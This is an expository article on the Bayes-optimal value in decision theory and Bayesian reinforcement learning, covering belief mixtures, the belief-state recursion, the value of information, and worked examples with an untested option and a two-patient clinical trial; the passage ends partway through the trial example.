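# The Bayes-optimal value: acting and learning under one expected-utility objective

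## The definition: utility averaged over a belief about the environment

The Bayes-optimal value is the highest expected utility an agent can reach when it doesn't know which environment it is in and weights the possible environments by a probability distribution. The idea comes from statistics and decision theory, and versions of it are used in economics, control engineering and reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from rewards). An action can bring a reward now and can also reveal information that improves later actions, and the Bayes-optimal value includes both effects.

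### Environments, policies and beliefs

*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the problem with an online shop. A retailer suggests a product to a visitor, who adds something to the basket, keeps browsing or checks out. The retailer then chooses the next suggestion. The retailer wants to maximize profit but does not know how visitors will respond to each product.

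The *environment* in this example is the rule by which visitors respond. In general, it is a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any *history*, the sequence of past actions and observations. Here the history is everything the retailer has suggested and everything visitors did in return. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) requires only that an action not change the probabilities of earlier observations, so a visitor's response can depend on an advertisement seen last month. Most of the literature uses a narrower class, *Markov decision processes*, in which the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action.

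A *policy* is a rule that picks an action for every possible history. Part of a policy might be "suggest the novel; if the visitor ignores it, suggest the cookbook." The *belief* is a probability distribution over the environments, meaning whole response rules, that the retailer considers possible. For example, if the retailer thinks people who buy one product of a brand are likely to want others of the same brand, the belief gives more weight to response rules with that feature.

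The *horizon* and the *discount factor* determine how far ahead the agent looks. The horizon is the number of steps whose rewards count. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward's weight once for each step of delay, so a reward k steps away has weight γ to the power k. If γ is below 1 and rewards are bounded, the total discounted reward stays finite even if the process never ends.

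### The value of a policy, known and unknown environment

If the retailer knew the response rule μ, the value of a policy π, written V(π, μ), would be the expected sum of discounted rewards when π runs in μ. The expectation would still be necessary because visitors behave somewhat randomly even when the rule is known. The best achievable value in μ is V*(μ).

Now take the knowledge of μ away and leave the retailer with a belief ξ, which gives each environment μ a weight ξ(μ). The value of a policy under the belief is the weighted sum

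V(π, ξ) = Σ ξ(μ) V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ,

and the Bayes-optimal value is the largest such sum that any policy attains:

V*(ξ) = max V(π, ξ), taken over all history-dependent policies π.

Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*, define it this way, with an integral in place of the sum when the possible environments form a continuum. The definition averages over environments before maximizing over policies, so the agent must use the same policy in every environment. An agent that could pick a different policy for each environment would obtain the average of the V*(μ), an upper bound that V*(ξ) generally cannot reach.

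The agent averages utility over every environment it considers possible, rather than planning only for the likeliest one. A response rule with a small weight can therefore decide the choice if a great deal of profit depends on it. Under this definition, information has value only through the rewards it later helps to bring in.

### Why average with subjective probabilities

The weights ξ(μ) may express only the agent's own opinion. The usual justification for treating them like the known odds of a lottery is the theory of *subjective expected utility* in Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Savage began with preferences between acts, where an act assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. The preferences must be complete (the agent can compare any two acts) and transitive. They must also obey the sure-thing principle: if two acts give the same outcome in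 some states, that shared outcome must not affect which act the agent prefers. Savage proved from these and some further axioms that the agent chooses as if it maximised the expectation of a single utility function over outcomes, under a single probability distribution over states.

This applies here if we treat a policy as an act and let a state specify both the true environment and how chance events within it turn out. *Classical subjective expected utility* (Cerreia Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2013) develops a version that fits this case closely. Its decision makers know that observations come from some process in a given class, but not which one. The result is a two-stage average, first over chance within each process and then over the processes, which is the form of V(π, ξ).

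How much this justifies depends on the axioms, and Daniel Ellsberg's thought experiment challenges the sure-thing principle. *Ambiguity preferences for health* describes two urns, one holding 50 red and 50 black balls and the other holding 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion. Ellsberg conjectured that people would rather bet on the known urn, whichever colour wins. No single probability distribution fits that pattern, because red and black in the unknown urn would each need a probability below one half. An agent that maximises V(π, ξ) with a belief that treats the colours symmetrically is indifferent between the urns for a single bet. If it may bet many times, with replacement and a free choice of colour, it prefers the unknown urn, because it can learn from early draws which colour to back. Anyone who regards the Ellsberg preference as reasonable will therefore reject the Bayes-optimal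 value as a standard.

Savage's proof also requires preferences over every function from states to outcomes, including combinations that no real policy could bring about. This looks like the lesser problem, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* cite later theorems by Bradley and by Gaifman and Liu that get similar results from weaker assumptions. *Uncertainty and computational complexity* points out that the framework also assumes that all new knowledge comes from sampling a random world. For sequential problems, this is the more awkward assumption, because an agent that has all the data but has not finished its calculations is uncertain in a way the theory does not represent. Almost every agent to which one would want to apply the theory is in that position, since V*(ξ) is typically very hard to compute.

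The theorem shows that there should be a belief, but not which belief to hold. It also gives a utility over whole outcomes. Assuming that this utility is a discounted sum of rewards is a separate modelling choice.

### One mixture in place of many environments

The definition so far involves two uncertainties, one about the environment and one from chance within it. They can be combined into one, and most of the theory depends on this.

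Let x stand for an observation together with its reward. Each environment μ gives a probability μ(x₁…xₙ | a₁…aₙ) to every sequence of observations, given the actions. Define the mixture M as the belief-weighted average of these:

M(x₁…xₙ | a₁…aₙ) = Σ ξ(μ) μ(x₁…xₙ | a₁…aₙ).

Veness and colleagues prove that M is itself an environment. They only need to check that summing M over all possible last observations gives M for the shorter sequence, whatever the last action was. Each μ has this property by definition, and a weighted sum of the μ has it too because the order of the two summations doesn't matter.

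What does M predict for the next step? Let h be the history so far, and write μ(h) for the probability that μ gives to the observations in h, given the actions in h. The next-step probability in M is the probability of the longer sequence divided by that of the shorter one:

M(x | h, a) = Σ ξ(μ) μ(h) μ(x | h, a) ÷ Σ ξ(μ) μ(h).

The factor in front of each μ(x | h, a), once divided by the denominator, is

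ξ(μ | h) = ξ(μ) μ(h) ÷ Σ ξ(ν) ν(h), with the sum over all environments ν.

This is Bayes' rule. The weight of an environment after h is its old weight multiplied by how well it predicted what happened, rescaled so that the weights sum to one. Hence

M(x | h, a) = Σ ξ(μ | h) μ(x | h, a),

which is the *posterior predictive* probability: average the predictions of all the environments, using the updated belief. Nobody had to add learning to the mixture by hand, since ordinary conditional probability produces it.

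*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) notes that the agent's own policy does not appear in Bayes' rule because the probability with which the policy chose its actions multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator, and so cancels. The agent should therefore draw the same conclusions from what it has seen whichever policy it followed, even though the policy affects what it gets to see.

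An expected utility is the sum, over complete histories, of each history's probability times its utility, so it is linear in the probabilities. For a fixed policy, the probability of each history under M is the weighted average of its probabilities under each μ, so the expected utility under M is the average of the expected utilities under each μ, with the same weights. Hutter states this as a theorem in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*: the value of π in the mixture equals Σ ξ(μ) V(π, μ). The two sides are equal for every policy, so they have the same maximum and the same maximising policies. The Bayes-optimal value can therefore be defined either as the best average over environments or as the optimal value in the single known environment M. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses the second definition, describing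 the Bayesian agent as the one that acts optimally in the mixture.

In the mixture M, visitors' decisions depend on one another, even if visitors decide independently under every response rule the retailer considers possible. If the first visitor buys the novel, the second becomes more likely to buy it too, because the first purchase shifts weight towards the rules under which the novel sells. An environment with response rates averaged once and for all lacks this dependence, so an agent planning in it has no reason to try something in order to learn from the result. Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Robust Bayesian reinforcement learning through tight lower bounds*, points out that the value of a policy in the averaged process generally differs from its average value across the processes, and that the averaged process may not belong to the set the agent considers possible. Planning in the averaged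 process is still a common shortcut (*average-environment planning*).

### The recursion over belief states

Since M is a single known environment, the standard method for known environments applies, which works backwards from the horizon. With one step left, the best action is the one with the highest expected reward. With two steps left, it is the one with the highest total of expected reward and the expected value of the situation it leads to, given that the agent will then act as well as possible. The same rule applies at each earlier step, back to the present. The calculation alternates between maximising over actions and averaging over observations, in the order in which they occur.

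Done literally, this attaches a value to every history. If all the possible environments are Markov decision processes, a much shorter description will do. Everything in the history that bears on the future then works through the current physical state s and the current belief ξ. Two histories that end in the same s and the same ξ leave the agent with identical prospects. The pair (s, ξ) is the *belief state*, and on belief states the backward calculation becomes

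V*(s, ξ) = max over a of [ R(s, a, ξ) + γ Σ P(s′, r | s, a, ξ) V*(s′, ξ′) ].

Here R(s, a, ξ) is the expected immediate reward of action a, averaged over the belief. P(s′, r | s, a, ξ) is the posterior predictive probability of reaching state s′ with reward r, and the sum runs over all such pairs. The new belief ξ′ is ξ updated by Bayes' rule after the agent takes a in s and sees s′ and r. In words, the value is the best action's expected reward plus the discounted expected value at the updated belief. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues give this equation for known rewards. *Bayesian Exploration Networks* (Fellows, Kaplowitz and colleagues, 2024) gives an equivalent one with whole histories in place of belief states. The number of reachable belief states grows exponentially with the horizon, which is why much of the later work concerns approximations.

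### Where learning enters

In the recursion, ξ′ is the belief the agent would hold after an observation it has not yet received. For each observation that an action might produce, the agent uses Bayes' rule to compute ξ′, then works out how well it could act with that belief. Veness and colleagues stress that the probabilities in their search procedure must change as the search moves into the future, to reflect what the agent would know by then.

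In the shop, the retailer might have one product that sells reliably and an unfamiliar one whose prospects look slightly worse. If visitors take to the unfamiliar product, the belief shifts in its favour and the plan continues with more of it. If they ignore it, the plan returns to the reliable seller, and the loss is small. Replacing ξ′ with ξ on the right-hand side removes this asymmetry, because the plan would then continue in the same way after either response. The result is average-environment planning. A *myopic* policy goes further and drops the second term, so only the next expected reward counts.

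*Exploitation* is taking the action with the best expected reward now, and *exploration* is taking an action partly for what it reveals. The recursion handles both by giving every action a single score. Information contributes to that score through V*(s′, ξ′), but only because the agent can act on what it learns. The updated belief ξ′, averaged over the possible observations, equals the present belief ξ, so the agent cannot expect to become more optimistic on average. But it can expect to make a better choice after each observation than it would have made without it. The resulting rise in expected utility is the *value of information*.

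Geometry also shows that information obtained without giving up utility cannot lower the Bayes-optimal value. For a fixed policy, V(π, ξ) is linear in the weights, so its graph is a straight line when there are only two environments. V*(ξ) is the upper edge of all these linear functions, which makes it convex. An observation moves the belief to one of several possible posteriors whose average is the prior, so the average of V* over those posteriors is at least V* at the prior. Gathering information can still sacrifice more utility than it gains, and then a Bayes-optimal agent goes without it. The 2016 thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* corrects the habit of treating the Bayes-optimal policy as pure exploitation, noting that "Bayes does explore (when it is Bayes optimal to do so)".

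In the view of Fellows and colleagues, Bayesian agents face no exploration–exploitation dilemma, and the dilemma is a pathology of methods that look for the optimal policy of an unknown environment. They are right about the objective, because given a belief there is a well-defined best policy, and balancing earning against learning is part of an ordinary maximisation. The difficulty is now in computing that policy and choosing the initial belief. Kleine Buening and colleagues see no clear first principle for choosing the belief when domain knowledge is lacking.

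### Subjective value and actual performance

The agent can in principle calculate V*(ξ) before it does anything. People can easily confuse this number with what the agent will actually earn. Let μ₀ be the true environment and π* the Bayes-optimal policy. Three quantities need separate names.

| Quantity | Policy | Where the rewards count |
|---|---|---|
| V*(ξ), the Bayes-optimal value | π*, the best policy under the belief | all possible environments, weighted by the belief |
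| V(π*, μ₀), actual expected performance | π*, the same policy | the true environment only |
| V*(μ₀), the informed optimum | the best policy for the true environment | the true environment only |

Actual performance never exceeds the informed optimum, and the gap between them is the *regret* of the Bayes-optimal policy in μ₀. V*(ξ) can be above or below both. A retailer who is too optimistic about visitors computes a V*(ξ) higher than anything the shop can earn, and one who is too pessimistic may earn more than expected. Kleine Buening and colleagues single out the one case in which the Bayes-optimal value correctly forecasts average earnings over many draws of the environment, which is when the environment really is drawn at random and the agent's belief matches the probabilities of that draw. Even then, the forecast can be far off for any single draw.

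The Bayes-optimal policy need not be the best policy for the true environment, as Dimitrakakis notes. It is a compromise among the environments the agent considers possible, which an agent that knew the true environment would not need to make. More data do not always lead the agent to the best policy. Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for the analysis of self-confirming policies*, describe someone who bets repeatedly on the colour of a ball from an urn with three colours and learns after each draw only whether the bet won. A bettor who settles on green learns precisely how often green wins. If green wins often enough, and the bettor thinks it unlikely that another colour wins more, continuing with green maximises expected utility. Black may in fact be the better bet, but the bettor will never see evidence that contradicts these beliefs.

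The definition implies a modest guarantee about actual performance. Hutter shows that no other policy does at least as well as π* in every environment the agent considers possible and strictly better in one of them. Each of these environments has positive weight, so such a policy would have a higher weighted sum than π*, which already has the highest. A policy can meet this guarantee and still perform badly in the true environment, provided it gains something in another.

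### Why the policy must be able to react

The maximum in V*(ξ) ranges over policies that depend on the whole history, and this dependence is essential to the definition. Consider a retailer who has to fix the full list of suggestions in advance. The retailer can still use Bayes' rule to learn from visitors' responses, but cannot change later suggestions as a result, so exploration has no benefit. Dimitrakakis calls such policies blind, and distinguishes them from memoryless policies, which react only to the current state. A memoryless policy can adjust its suggestions as a visitor moves from page to page, but it cannot use what the first ninety-nine visitors did to choose suggestions for the hundredth.

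In a known Markov decision process, an agent gains nothing from remembering the past, because some policy that looks only at the current state (and, with a finite horizon, the number of steps left) is already optimal. When the environment is uncertain, memory can help, because past observations carry information about how the environment works. The agent still doesn't need to randomize, since for any belief ξ some deterministic history-dependent policy attains V*(ξ), as Kleine Buening and colleagues recall. A Bayes-optimal agent can therefore explore deliberately, without the occasional random actions that practical learning methods often use.

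The number of history-dependent policies explodes as the horizon grows, which makes it hard to search for the best one. Dimitrakakis therefore computes a nearly optimal memoryless policy, which gives a lower bound on V*(ξ), and recomputes it at intervals as data come in. The agent does learn this way, because its behaviour changes as its belief improves. But it doesn't account for the next revision when it plans, so it never gives up expected utility for an observation that only a revised plan could use.

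## A known option and an untested one

An agent chooses between two options in each of ten rounds. The known option always gives a reward of 0.5. The untested option is either good, and always gives 1, or bad, and always gives 0. The agent assigns probability p = 0.4 to the untested option being good, and trying it once reveals whether it is. All rounds count equally. This problem is small enough to solve by hand, but several common ways of simplifying the Bayes-optimal calculation get it wrong.

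### Ten rounds by hand

An agent that never tries the untested option earns 10 × 0.5 = 5. An agent that tries it in the first round expects 0.4 from that round and then knows which option is better. In each of the nine remaining rounds it earns 1 if the option turned out good and 0.5 if it turned out bad, an average of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. Its expected total is therefore 0.4 + 9 × 0.7 = 6.7.

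The agent does not gain by waiting, because it learns nothing from the known option and would face the same choice later with fewer rounds left. Trying the untested option in the first round gives the Bayes-optimal value of 6.7. Trying it in the second round instead gives 0.5 + 0.4 + 8 × 0.7 = 6.5, and every further round of delay lowers the total by another 0.2.

If the agent were going to be told before the first round whether the untested option is good, it would expect 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 7. No policy can exceed this value, called the *known-environment bound*. The Bayes-optimal value is 0.3 lower because the agent has to try the option to find out. With probability 0.6 the option is bad and the agent gives up one payment of 0.5, an expected loss of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

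The same comparison works for any belief p and any number n of rounds left. Trying first brings pn + (1 − p)(n − 1)/2, and never trying brings n/2. The difference is

[ p(n + 1) − 1 ] / 2,

so trying is optimal when p exceeds 1/(n + 1). With ten rounds left the threshold is 1/11, or about 0.09. With two rounds left it is 1/3, and in the last round it is 1/2, because the answer is then useless and only the immediate payment matters. The agent explores only when there is time to use what it learns. Discounting has the same effect as a deadline. If the process never ends and the discount factor is γ, the same algebra gives the threshold 1/(n + 1) with n = 1/(1 − γ), so γ = 0.9 corresponds exactly to ten rounds.

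The agent does not need a precise belief here. With ten rounds left, the first move is the same for every p above 0.09, so an agent unsure whether p is 0.2 or 0.6 can act without deciding which is right.

With ten rounds, the value as a function of p is

V*(p) = max( 5, 4.5 + 5.5p ).

The graph of V* follows the higher of two straight lines, so it is convex. The flat line is the value of never trying, the rising line is the value of trying first, and they cross at p = 1/11. The known-environment bound is the straight line 5 + 5p. It touches V* at p = 0 and p = 1, where the agent has nothing to learn, and is furthest above V* at p = 1/11, where the agent is indifferent between trying and not trying.

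### Two shortcuts that never try the option

An agent that uses average-environment planning replaces the two possible environments with a single one in which the untested option gives an average reward of 0.4 in every round, whatever happened in earlier rounds. This is less than the known option's 0.5, so the agent takes the known option. Taking it doesn't change the agent's belief, so the agent makes the same choice in every later round and never tries the untested option, even if it recomputes its plan each time.

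Fellows and colleagues call this kind of planning myopic, although the agent may plan many rounds ahead while holding its belief fixed. They regard it as the most common approximation in Bayesian reinforcement learning, "whether intentional or not". Some designers adopt it without noticing, by giving the agent a value function that depends on the current state, not the history.

Another shortcut is to compute, for each possible environment, the best total the agent could earn after a given first action if it knew that environment, and then average these totals over the agent's belief. Trying the untested option first gives 10 if it is good and 4.5 if it is bad, for an average of 6.7. Taking the known option first gives 9.5 if the untested one is good, since the agent would switch to it from the second round, and 5 if it is bad, for an average of 6.8. The agent therefore takes the known option.

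The score of 6.7 is correct because trying the untested option reveals the truth about it. The score of 6.8 for taking the known option first is wrong because it assumes that the agent will know the truth in round two without having done anything to find out. The correct score is 6.5. In round two the agent repeats the calculation, again expects the uncertainty to disappear after one more round, and again puts off trying the untested option.

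| Method, with p = 0.4 and ten rounds | Score of the known option | Score of the untested option | First choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal recursion | 6.5 | 6.7 | untested |
| Average-environment planning | 5.0 | 4.9 | known |
| Averaging each environment's optimal value | 6.8 | 6.7 | known |
| Myopic policy (next reward only) | 0.5 | 0.4 | known |

Both shortcuts do only as well here as the myopic policy. Under each, the scores of the two options differ by p − 0.5 however many rounds remain, so neither shortcut tries the untested option unless p exceeds 0.5. The loss from never trying it grows with the number of rounds, n. At p = 0.4, an agent that never tries it falls short of the Bayes-optimal value by 0.2n − 0.3, which is 1.7 for ten rounds and 199.7 for a thousand.

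Fellows and colleagues call the second shortcut QBRL and prove that it can fall arbitrarily far short of the Bayes-optimal value. Their proof concerns policies that mix the best policies for the individual environments. It uses a well-known problem in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors and the agent may listen before opening one. An agent that knew where the tiger was would never listen, so no mixture of these policies includes listening. Mixing would do better with the untested option, because trying it is the best action in one of the two environments.

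The shortcut can still be useful. Dimitrakakis (2013), in *Monte-Carlo utility estimates for Bayesian reinforcement learning*, used averages of optimal values directly to choose actions and reported higher rewards than competing methods obtained. The shortcut fails when an agent can avoid learning indefinitely while still expecting to learn.

### Convexity and the two bounds

V* is convex for any number of environments. If the agent mixes two beliefs ξ₁ and ξ₂ with weights λ and 1 − λ, then

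V*(λξ₁ + (1 − λ)ξ₂) = max over π of [ λV(π, ξ₁) + (1 − λ)V(π, ξ₂) ]
≤ λV*(ξ₁) + (1 − λ)V*(ξ₂).

Only the right-hand side allows a different policy for each belief. Kleine Buening and colleagues add that if the agent keeps the policy that is optimal for one belief ξ₀ while the belief varies, the value of that policy is a straight line that touches V* at ξ₀. The gap between this line and V* is the value an agent loses by planning with the wrong belief. For example, an agent that believes p = 0.05 never tries the option, and it loses 1.7 if the appropriate belief is p = 0.4.

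Carrying the argument as far as it will go, with a separate policy for each environment, gives the known-environment bound, and any single policy π gives a lower bound:

V(π, ξ) ≤ V*(ξ) ≤ Σ ξ(μ) V*(μ).

In the example the three quantities are 5, 6.7 and 7, if π is the policy of never trying.

These bounds divide a policy's expected regret into two parts. An agent that never tries the untested option expects to earn 2 less than an agent that knows the truth. No policy could avoid losing 0.3 of this, which comes from ignorance, and the other 1.7 comes from bad planning. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that the same division holds for every policy and every belief, so an algorithm can have a large regret without having planned badly.

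The bounds also save computation. Dimitrakakis (2018), in *Tree Exploration for Bayesian RL Exploration*, used them in a search through possible future beliefs. For the lower bound, he took the policy that is best in the average environment and calculated what it would earn across all the possible environments. The agent can stop searching when one action's lower bound is at least as high as every other action's upper bound.

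In the example, trying the untested option is worth exactly 6.7, because no uncertainty remains afterwards. The figure of 6.8 for the known option, which misled the agent when used as a score, is still useful as an upper bound. It is above 6.7, so the agent can't decide yet and looks one round further. Taking the known option and then trying the untested one is worth 6.5, and taking the known option twice is worth at most 0.5 + 0.5 + 8 × 0.7 = 6.6. Both are below 6.7, so the agent tries the untested option first.

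In a test with eight possible environments, Dimitrakakis found that the lower bound from the average environment was tight when nearly all the belief's weight lay on one environment. The bound was loose when the belief was spread over many of them, which is when exploration matters most.

### Free information never lowers expected utility

A free, infallible inspection of the untested option before the first round would raise the agent's expected total from 6.7 to 7. A free observation can never lower the expected total, even if it is unreliable.

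This follows from convexity, because the beliefs that an observation may produce average out to the present belief. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, proves it directly for a single decision. An agent that looks first can choose separately after each result, which in expectation is never worse than making one choice for all results. The proof extends to sequences of decisions if a whole policy replaces the single act.

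The information has positive value only if it might change what the agent does. Suppose the inspection gives the right verdict 80 per cent of the time, whether the option is good or bad. A favourable verdict raises p to 0.73 and an unfavourable one lowers it to 0.14. Both are above the threshold of 1/11, so the agent tries the option in either case, and its expected total before the inspection is still 6.7. An inspection that is right 95 per cent of the time has some value, because an unfavourable verdict lowers p to 0.03, which is below the threshold, and the agent leaves the option alone. Its expected total before the inspection is then about 6.89.

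Several authors found the theorem independently. In *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, a note he wrote in the 1920s and never published, Ramsey (1990) considered an agent that can adjust its action smoothly. He proved that this agent's expected advantage is strictly convex in the probability of the unknown proposition, so any relevant information has positive value. The 80 per cent inspection can be relevant but worthless because the agent has only two options, so V* has straight segments. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) draws attention to a neglected version that Hosiasson published in 1931. David Blackwell's work on comparing experiments followed in 1951. Leonard Savage proved a form of the theorem in 1954, and Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer treated it in 1961. Philosophers call it Good's theorem, after I. J. Good's short proof of 1967.

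The theorem concerns expectations before the evidence arrives, so true evidence can still lead to a worse outcome. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, imagines someone who thinks sun, wind and rain equally likely. Staying indoors is worth 8, and going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain. Without further evidence, the person stays in, because going out has an expected utility of only 7. If the person learns that it is not raining, that rises to 10, so the person goes out. If it is windy, the person then gets 6 instead of the 8 from staying in. Even so, finding out whether it is raining raises expected utility from 8 to about 9.3.

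### When the theorem fails

Information may not be worth paying for. In the example, an agent should pay up to 0.3 for an infallible inspection and nothing for one that is right 80 per cent of the time. Even when no payment is involved, an observation can destroy the thing that made the answer useful. Skyrms recalls a film scene in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check that it is, which uses up the match.

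Other people's reactions can also leave the agent worse off for having made an observation. Suppose that the supplier of the known option pays only 0.2 a round to anyone who has had the untested one inspected. With an infallible inspection, the agent can then expect 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2, well below the 6.7 it could expect without one. The theorem doesn't cover this case because its proof requires the same options, with the same consequences, to be available after the observation as before. It would apply if the agent could have the inspection done secretly.

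The agent must also expect to use the evidence properly. Pettigrew describes four equally likely worlds, numbered 1 to 4 and arranged in a circle, in which the agent learns only that it is in its actual world or one of the two neighbours. The agent may bet that its world's number is odd, bet that it is even, or decline. A winning bet gains 4 and a losing bet loses 6. Without evidence, the agent declines. In world 1, it learns that it is in world 4, 1 or 2, bets on even because two of the three are even, and loses. It loses in every other world for the same reason, so receiving free, true evidence makes the agent certain to lose 6.

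The possible pieces of evidence overlap, and the agent ignores what it could infer from receiving one piece and not another. A Bayes-optimal agent that follows the recursion over beliefs avoids this mistake because it updates on the observation it actually receives. Only world 1 produces the message "4, 1 or 2", so such an agent would know from the message that it is in world 1.

Finally, the theorem depends on a version of expected utility in which acts are not evidence about the state of the world. Under *evidential decision theory*, an agent judges an act by what it would expect if it learned that it had performed that act. Skyrms shows how this can lead an agent to refuse free information in Newcomb's problem. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque one holds $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor expected the agent to take only the opaque box, and nothing otherwise. The predictor offers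 to let the agent look inside the opaque box before choosing. An evidential agent knows that it would take both boxes after looking, whatever it saw, and regards this as a sign that the opaque box is empty, so it declines to look. The refusal is consistent with the agent's own theory, so it counts against the agent only for someone who already accepts that free information is worth having.

Agents who do not assign a single probability to each proposition may also have reason to turn down free evidence. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem does not extend to them under plausible decision rules, though the result depends on how such an agent plans a sequence of choices. Anyone who rejected the Bayes-optimal value because of Ellsberg's urns may therefore have to give up the theorem too.

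### Dividing an action's value into three parts

Since free information can't lower the value, the score of an action in the example has a natural division. Write V*ₙ for the value with n rounds left, and ξₓ for the belief after observation x. The score of action a is then

R(a, ξ) + V*ₙ₋₁(ξ) + [ Σ P(x | a) V*ₙ₋₁(ξₓ) − V*ₙ₋₁(ξ) ].

Each option's value is the sum of its immediate reward, the value of continuing with the belief unchanged, and the value of the information it provides. The information term is never negative, by convexity. The untested option has a value of 0.4 + 6.0 + 0.3 = 6.7, and the known option has a value of 0.5 + 6.0 + 0 = 6.5. The agent therefore chooses the untested option, giving up 0.1 in immediate reward for information worth 0.3.

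The 0.3 measures the benefit of having the answer before the next nine rounds rather than finding it out during them. An agent that can never try the option gets only 5, but the information is worth less than that figure suggests because the middle term already allows for trying the option in the next round. With two rounds left the information is worth 0.2, and in the last round it is worth nothing.

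Some methods estimate the information term because it is hard to compute exactly. *Model-Based Bayesian Exploration* (2013) starts from the average of each environment's optimal values, the shortcut that gave 6.8 for the known option and 6.7 for the untested one. It then gives each action a bonus for what the agent would gain by learning that action's exact value. In the example, the bonuses are 1.02 for the known option and 1.28 for the untested one, which bring the totals to 7.82 and 7.98, so the agent tries the untested option. This is the right choice, even though the known option should get no bonus because taking it reveals nothing. With one round left, the agent would still try the untested option, because the bonus counts knowledge it has no time to use.

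Ghavamzadeh and colleagues see looking only one step ahead as the main limitation. A single unreliable inspection, which is right 80 per cent of the time, is worth nothing because neither result would change the agent's choice. Two independent inspections are worth about 0.11, because two unfavourable results lower p to 0.04 and the agent then leaves the option alone. An agent that values inspections one at a time would therefore never carry out the first one.

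The division is harder to interpret when actions also change a physical state. An agent may learn something by arriving in a new place, and "continuing with the belief unchanged" then describes a combination of place and belief that cannot occur. Suppose that an action leads to the left room in environment A and to the right room in environment B, and that A has a prize only in its right room while B has one only in its left. The agent thinks A and B equally likely and cannot change rooms afterwards. If it keeps its old belief on arrival, it expects half a prize in either room. With the correct belief it expects none. The information term is therefore minus half a prize. Learning has done no damage, and the term is negative only because the old belief ignores what the arrival revealed and so overvalues the room.

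The two-option example has no physical state to change, so the updated beliefs average to the old belief, and the information term is non-negative by convexity. When the agent can move between states and considers each possible next state separately, the beliefs it would hold in that state need not average to the old belief, so this proof no longer holds.

*BAMDP Shaping* (2024) avoids part of the difficulty by splitting the value of a situation the agent has already reached into two parts. The first is what the physical state would be worth if the agent had learned nothing, so it is higher for a state closer to a known goal. The second is the change in value due to what the agent has learned, which can be negative. After one try of the untested option, good news raises the value of the last nine rounds from 6 to 9, and bad news lowers it to 4.5. Averaged over the belief, the change is again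 0.3. The split helps explain two kinds of artificial reward that designers add to learning systems. A bonus for novelty stands in for information, and a bonus for progress stands in for a better physical position.

Ambrogioni (2021), in *Knowledge is reward*, measures the value of current information using *cross-value*, the value of being in one environment while acting optimally for another. If the untested option is good, an agent that treats it as bad earns 5 over ten rounds instead of 10. Ambrogioni uses such differences to reward an agent as soon as it gains useful knowledge, before that knowledge has raised its earnings, and to train exploration separately from exploitation.

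### Is there still an exploration–exploitation dilemma?

Fellows and colleagues argue that Bayesian agents face no such dilemma because a Bayes-optimal policy depends only on the history, which the agent always has. An agent that instead aims at the best policy for the true environment must decide how much to explore, because that policy depends on a fact the agent does not have.

In the example, the agent compares expected utilities of 6.7 and 6.5, so it needs no separate rule for when to explore. It still makes a trade-off, accepting 0.4 instead of 0.5 in the first round. This would be a dilemma if the agent had two aims and no common measure for them, but expected utility provides that measure.

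The calculation was easy because the agent could learn everything from one try. Suppose instead there are ten options, each paying 1 or 0 at random with its own unknown, constant probability. The belief then depends on how many successes and failures each option has produced. After a hundred rounds there are about 5 × 10²¹ possible sets of counts, and the recursion as it stands needs a value for each. Fellows and colleagues describe exact solutions as hopelessly intractable in all but the simplest domains, and add that maintaining the belief and averaging over it can be as hard as the planning.

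An agent that cannot do the calculation has to approximate it, and some approximations can bring the dilemma back. The agents that kept taking the known option never explored, even though they had the right belief and the right objective. Their designer would have to add a rule that makes them try new things, and then decide without the Bayes-optimal value how often they should do so.

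## Allocating patients in a clinical trial

A clinical trial in which a treatment either works or fails has the same form as the problem with ten options. Each treatment has its own unknown success rate, each patient is a round, and a success earns a reward of 1. Statisticians call this a *multi-armed bandit problem*, after the arms of slot machines. The full recursion is usually too large to compute here too, but in the 1970s Gittins and Jones found a faster exact method for the case in which each patient counts for slightly less than the one before.

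*Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (Villar, Bowden and Wason, 2015) compares the shortcut with equal randomisation in simulated trials. With the shortcut, many more patients received the better treatment, but far fewer trials ended with a statistically significant result.

### Counts as beliefs

Let q be the unknown success rate of a treatment. A *Beta belief* with parameters a and b gives each possible value of q a density proportional to

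q^(a − 1) × (1 − q)^(b − 1).

With a = b = 1 the belief is uniform, meaning every rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely. By Bayes' rule, a success multiplies the density by q, which adds 1 to a, and a failure multiplies it by 1 − q, which adds 1 to b. The belief therefore keeps the same form. The probability that the next patient's treatment succeeds is the mean, a/(a + b). Starting from the uniform belief, three successes and one failure give a = 4, b = 2 and a mean of 2/3, whatever the order of the results.

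The model treats patients as interchangeable, so there is no physical state to track. The belief state is one pair of counts for each treatment.

### Two patients and an untested treatment

A doctor has two patients to treat, one after the other. The standard treatment has a known success rate c. The new treatment is untested, and the doctor has a uniform belief about its success rate, with a mean of 1/2. With only one patient, the doctor should choose the new treatment only if c is below 1/2.

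Suppose the first of the two patients gets the new treatment. A success raises its mean to 2/3, and a failure lowers it to 1/3. If c lies between these values, the doctor repeats the new treatment after a success and returns to the standard one after a failure. The expected number of successes is

1/2 + 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × c = 5/6 + c/2.

Giving both patients the standard treatment yields 2c. Trying the new treatment first is better when c is below 5/9, or about 0.556.

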